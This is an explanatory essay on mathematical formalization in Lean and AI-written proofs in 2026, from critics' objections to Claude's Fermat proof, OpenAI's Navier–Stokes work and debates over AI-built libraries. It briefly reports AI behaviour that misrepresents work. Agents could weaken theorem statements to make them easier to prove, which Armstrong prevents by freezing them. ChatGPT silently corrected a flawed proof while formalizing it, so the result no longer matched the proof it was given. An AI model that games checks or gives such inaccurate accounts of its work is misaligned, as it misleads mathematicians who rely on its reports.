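Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, has been the campaign's most persistent critic. In early 2022 he replied to Lean's users in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*. He wrote that his reaction to formalization was "boredom", not fear or anger. He did not object to people enjoying it, but he rejected the claim that mathematicians are wrong not to adopt it and will one day have to. Even if journals required formal proofs, he argued, the rule would affect the content of mathematics as little as requiring a particular typesetting system does, and would interrupt people's thinking much more. In his view, writing a good definition is a creative act, and its acceptance is a social process. He quoted Scholze, who had said that he cared most about definitions.

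That last argument is weaker than Harris supposed. The people building mathlib also spend much of their time on definitions, and Gouëzel's year on manifolds was not clerical work. Buzzard replied, to another interviewer, that Lean "forces you to become an artist".

Harris was also concerned about the power of technology companies. He had learned indirectly that a colleague agreed with what he wrote about a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians but could not say so publicly because of a confidentiality agreement with a Silicon Valley company. Harris expected formalization to remain marginal to mathematicians, but added that "all bets are off" if enough industry money arrived. The money arrived, and by 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were producing formal proofs of major theorems.

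Other mathematicians and historians raised different objections in Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (March 2026). Aravind Asok of the University of Southern California said that the literature contains many errors but that mathematics is "remarkably robust", which makes it hard to justify spending months formalizing a proof. He suggested that mathematicians might simply write less. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof should be the defining feature of mathematics.

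Several of them worried about uniformity and compared Lean with Bourbaki, a secret group of mostly French mathematicians who began rewriting mathematics in a very abstract style in the 1930s. As Bourbaki's influence spread, the Italian school of algebraic geometry faded. Its work had been full of errors but had a geometric style that Asok thinks worth preserving. In mathlib, everyone has to share one definition of each concept, and changing it can break every proof that uses it. Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University said she had found many cases in which people's attention shifted from the mathematics to the behaviour of the system. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University thinks mathlib's process has worked well so far, but she would like mathematicians to use more than one proof assistant.

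Massot, who admires Bourbaki, replied that abstraction forces people to see what makes an argument work. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University defended the shared definitions because they let mathematicians use each other's results off the shelf, without having to understand how each was made.

The article also reported that Lean suits number theory better than graph theory. That seems too pessimistic, since Bhavik Mehta and Yaël Dillies had formalized Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a central theorem about large graphs, by 2021. The worry about uniformity is harder to answer, because the parts of a library need common definitions to work together. Asok's objection about time became much weaker within six months.

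### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. In 2019 Buzzard said that with $100 million and ten years he could get a team together to formalize a proof, and that no "proper mathematician" would care.

He later got £1 million over five years from the EPSRC, a British public research funder, for a smaller goal. He promised to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, leaving those results unproved in Lean. He also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib and to create an interactive document for exploring a modern version of the proof, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Taylor and others. The project began in 2024.

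On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had formalized a complete proof in 11 days. The proof has more than 13 million lines, over five times the size of mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of copies of Claude worked on it together, but their early attempts failed because they lost track of what had been done and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so that each copy could pick a useful one to prove next. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

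Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. The argument starts from a supposed solution to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where p is prime. From this solution one can write down a cubic curve, called a Frey curve. Wiles and Taylor showed that a large class of curves, including this one, is modular, meaning that each corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. But Ken Ribet had already shown that a Frey curve could not be modular, so there is no solution.

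One of Claude's steps works only when p is at least 17. That is enough, as Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's blog post on the announcement, explains. Four mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for a class of primes called regular, which includes every odd prime below 37. (Every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and Fermat's own argument deals with 4.)

Buzzard nearly missed the news because he was at a music festival in Wales with poor reception when Anthropic's email arrived, and he assumed the sender was a crank. When he did look, he compiled the whole proof on a machine with 96 processor cores, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling mathlib. He also ran a program called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem Lean had checked was the intended one and that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

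These checks cover the final theorem, not whether each intermediate result matches the literature. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare some of these results with the original papers. Some of Claude's versions apply only to Frey curves, and others use different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error, but a narrow version is less useful for other purposes.

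Buzzard wrote that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work, since he was already 99.9% sure the proof was correct and most number theorists were 100% sure. He was excited about what it implied for other proofs. If an AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can also check new papers as they appear and find out exactly what authors assume when they call a result "known to the experts". He expected to learn whether his "paranoia" about the Langlands program, a huge network of conjectures and theorems in his field, was justified.

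His own project continues because the grant paid for more than verifying one theorem. Claude didn't formalize the modern proof, and Buzzard doubted that Anthropic would write the document for human readers or add the definitions to mathlib. In the announcement he had called AI-written formalizations "robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Claude's formalization "probably has little ongoing value". The statements are compatible because Claude could build each layer of its proof on the last without the layers being convenient for anyone else to use.

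### The Annals Challenge

On 13 August, while Claude was still working on Fermat, Buzzard had announced another project in Xena's *The Annals Challenge*. His team had written formal statements, without proofs, of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals of Mathematics, the journal whose referees had given up on Hales's proof. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) counts 207 papers in the volumes covered, from 2020 to mid-2026, so the 50 are about a quarter of the total. The funder, Renaissance Philanthropy, describes a larger plan in *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements*, with hundreds of statements from top journals.

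Buzzard told Felix, Imperial's student newspaper, that people mostly tested AI on olympiad problems or undergraduate material, which humans already know how to solve. An AI that can write a Lean proof of one of his team's statements has digitized the paper and checked it for errors. Anyone can submit proofs to LeanEval, a public leaderboard that checks them automatically.

The project is also a start on the database that Hales proposed in 2017, and it gives a rough measure of progress since Buzzard's 2019 talk, in which he said that a mathematician would very probably find it impossible even to state current work in any proof assistant. Writing the 50 statements required many new definitions, which his team added to mathlib. Buzzard has asked other mathematicians to state more of the theorems, but he expects that stating anywhere near all of them will be very hard. Some involve objects, such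 as the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, that someone must first define in Lean.

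## What the article expected from automation and AI, and what happened

Most of the forecasts in Hartnett's article were cautious. Heather Macbeth told Quanta Magazine that it would "likely be decades" before Lean was a research tool, and Hartnett wrote that Lean would not be solving open problems "anytime soon". He also reported two hopes, neither with a date, that have turned out better than those forecasts: that AI would formalize textbooks and that proof assistants would review papers submitted to journals.

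### A research tool in decades

The first counterexample to Macbeth's forecast was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, Scholze's challenge to check the theorem behind condensed mathematics. He published it on 5 December 2020, two months after the article appeared. Lee's *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) dates its completion to 14 July 2022 and names at least 20 participants, including Macbeth.

Scholze's proof needed only minor corrections, according to slides from Lean (2026). More surprisingly, the team did the work without fully understanding the proof. Lean tracks what a user still has to prove, so people can work on one step without keeping the rest in mind. Scholze described the program as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". This was clearly a use of Lean in research, since the theorem was new and its author was unsure of it. But the work took specialists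 19 months, and few other mathematicians would have had access to such a team.

Autoformalization, in which an AI system writes the Lean code with little or no human help, came into ordinary use in 2026. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, who works on differential equations in Paris, lists what he and his collaborators formalized within two or three weeks that autumn.

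| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the equations of fluid flow | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two related theorems on when fluid flow stays smooth | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A new paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| A new paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher | Not stated | 381,000 |

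Defining a perfectoid space, by comparison, had taken eight months and about 16,000 lines. AI systems tend to write long-winded code, so line counts are a poor measure of mathematical content, but the difference in time is real.

Armstrong starts by giving the relevant papers to one AI agent, which maps which statements in the proof imply which others. The most important statements are then written in Lean and frozen, so that the agents writing the proofs can't make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement. Up to 12 of these agents work at once. A cheap model writes much of the code and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. The agents run on a server, so they keep working after Armstrong closes his laptop. He recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and ideally both.

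*Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) offers some evidence that this works for people who aren't enthusiasts. Taylor thinks he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in autumn 2025, but ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. More than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers in Lean.

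Taylor also uses Lean on unfinished work. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six parts that must fit together at the end, so a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Once Lean has confirmed a part, he can take bigger risks with the next. In a preface to Taylor's post, Buzzard wrote that he would probably not have believed it in 2024. The change Macbeth had expected to take "decades" took about six years. Her forecast was reasonable if people were going to keep writing nearly all the code, as they did in 2020.

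### Open problems

Morrison's demonstration showed that a Lean user must supply the idea for a proof. Hartnett added that users could not even state any of the Millennium Prize problems with mathlib. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, with a Lean proof. The problem was whether smooth flow in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can break down by developing a singularity in finite time, even when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work involved 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model.

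According to the OpenAI statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it. The idea still didn't come from Lean, so Hartnett was right about the program he was describing, but he didn't foresee that another program could supply the idea.

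How much people contributed to the agents' work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

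Mathematicians soon began studying the consequences. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, in their paper on Armstrong's list, show that OpenAI's smooth force cannot be replaced by an analytic one, meaning one that a power series describes near every point. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, came in November.

Between the two, on 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from its unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If each group answers one problem, that is a success rate of about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The title of one paper in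 the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) states that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always get different colours.

Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues". Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that Lean catches.

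Hartnett's point about missing definitions has held up better. The Hodge conjecture, also a Millennium problem, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. It predicts which of their topological features come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which connects the smaller shapes to the features, and mathlib doesn't have that map. In November, Buzzard reported on Xena that a proposed formal statement, submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib.

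### Machines that read textbooks

Christian Szegedy told Hartnett that "way less than one-thousandth of one percent" of mathematics had been formalized, and hoped that AI would read and formalize textbooks. He co-founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and later moved to Math Inc., a start-up that works on autoformalization.

Others autoformalized textbooks first, and Hales lists the milestones. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported autoformalizing large parts of James Munkres's topology textbook in a proof assistant other than Lean. The work took two weeks and produced 130,000 lines. In May, a group at Meta autoformalized much of the content of 26 textbooks.

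Szegedy's percentage is harder to update, because nobody knows how long a complete formalization would be. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) cites the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's estimate of 10 billion lines. By that estimate, mathlib's 2.5 million lines contain 0.025% of mathematics.

The benchmark *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) gives a better idea of what AI can do with a textbook. Human experts wrote and checked formal statements of 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, many of them MIT course materials. Most of the theorems need definitions or lemmas that mathlib lacks. Nine AI models received the formal statements and the written proofs, and had to produce Lean proofs for at most $200 per theorem.

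GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 theorems. At least one other model solved one of the 60 it missed, and no model solved the other 59. All nine models solved 129. Theorems that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, whatever the field. Most of the difficulty was in the background material, since 94% of the proof code in Astra's solutions was in supporting definitions and lemmas rather than in the proofs of the target theorems. This agrees with Hartnett's main claim in 2020 that a library was needed.

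The models also depended heavily on Lean. When two of them had one attempt at each of 230 of the theorems, with no tools and no chance to revise, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 163 to 6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 148 to 3. AI systems seem to need feedback on their errors, like the buzzer in Buzzard's sudoku app, even more than people do.

AutoformBench tests only part of what Szegedy hoped for, because people wrote the formal statements. A system that formalizes a textbook unaided must also write those statements, and Lean cannot check whether they match the book's meaning.

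### What a Lean check certifies

That problem also affects the hope that proof assistants would review papers. In his November post, Buzzard listed four questions to ask when someone claims that a proof "is checked in Lean": whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. *The Footprint Moved*, a page on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, quotes the last two.

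Buzzard illustrated the first question with a short piece of Lean that amounts to this:

```lean
def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement it gives is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, a counterexample. The theorem needs the assumption that a, b and c are not 0. Lean compiles the definition without an error because a false statement can still be well-formed.

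An error of this kind shows up as soon as someone tries to prove the statement. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. For example, if the assumptions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and the theorem is trivially true. Lean will accept the proof, and only someone who reads the statement will notice the error.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which says that every such group is on a certain list. Understanding the formal statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. If one of the definitions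 described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and therefore unprovable. But the statement could still be provable if a definition was too broad.

OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily have assumed that the file verified the paper.

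Even when a Lean statement matches the written theorem exactly, Lean's acceptance doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when it is really (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result.

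Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the paper controls the derivatives of a function by using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem uses five. The functions have derivatives of every order, so the difference probably doesn't matter to the final result, which Lean accepted. But it means that Lean has not checked the lemma as stated in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues say that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, not that it is wrong. They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst possible cases of ambiguity, so it is little evidence of how often translations of ordinary papers contain errors.

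Lean can do part of a journal referee's job by establishing that a theorem is true, provided that someone has read the formal statement. A person, or another AI, still has to judge whether the paper's own argument works and whether anyone can follow it. Avigad and colleagues, for example, see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, but call the written proof "mostly incomprehensible".

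Buzzard's fourth question no longer sounds far-fetched. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1. The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a complicated kind of definition, which made it possible to prove anything. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. De Moura's team published a fix for the kernel one hour after receiving the bug report.

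Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent and relies on the official kernel to check it. A compiler bug could still cause errors, so there is also a version in another programming language. An AI system would probably need several unrelated bugs at once to get a false theorem past all of these kernels.

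### Is AI-written code a library?

Hartnett expected mathlib to take decades to match the content of a research library. AI could now write that much code far sooner, but mathematicians disagree about whether the result would be a library or only a very large collection of proofs.

Asher's essay, published on 28 September, argues for speed. He expects machines to produce more mathematics than people can read, and argues that machines can build only on what someone has already formalized. His best example is OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The new argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a part of number theory that mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory had about 33,000 lines, while the complete one had 1.2 million. At present each project has to repeat such work for itself, and Asher wants it done once. He supports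 Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would build a single public library in which every concept has one definition.

Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues replied to calls of this kind on 16 October. They also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, with AI doing much of the work, but they think "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". In their view, when a theorem is not in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They fear that a rushed library would waste millions of dollars, discourage better work and make it hard to raise support for a second attempt.

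Their main example is sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space. A team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's solution in eight dimensions when, in February 2026, Math Inc. "tried to hijack" the project, as they put it, with an AI-written proof. The team soon found that cleaning up this code wasn't worth the effort, so they threw it away and wrote their own, still with plenty of help from AI. Math Inc.'s next proof, for 24 dimensions, ran to about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Hales lists Math Inc.'s work among the year's milestones. Both accounts can be true, since the code showed that the theorem was right but was hard to reuse.

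The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Asher concedes that Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be difficult to build on, and that a library of 10 billion lines, more than 750 times as long as that proof, would need much stronger infrastructure than Lean has today. They disagree about whether to begin at full speed and improve the code later. The sphere-packing case is evidence against doing so, but it dates from early 2026, and Taylor reports that AI-written code has improved dramatically since. If AI can soon rewrite a bad library cheaply, the code itself will do little lasting harm, but the damage to funding and to people's willingness to try again would be harder to undo.

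David Muñoz-Lahoz has already taken the slower approach on a smaller scale, building a reusable library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, which he wrote with Liehr and Taylor, treats building such a library and checking a single result as different jobs that need different methods. According to Taylor, Muñoz-Lahoz set out to make a high-quality library with AI writing code, had the core theory in place within two months, and then began teaching other mathematicians how to add to it.
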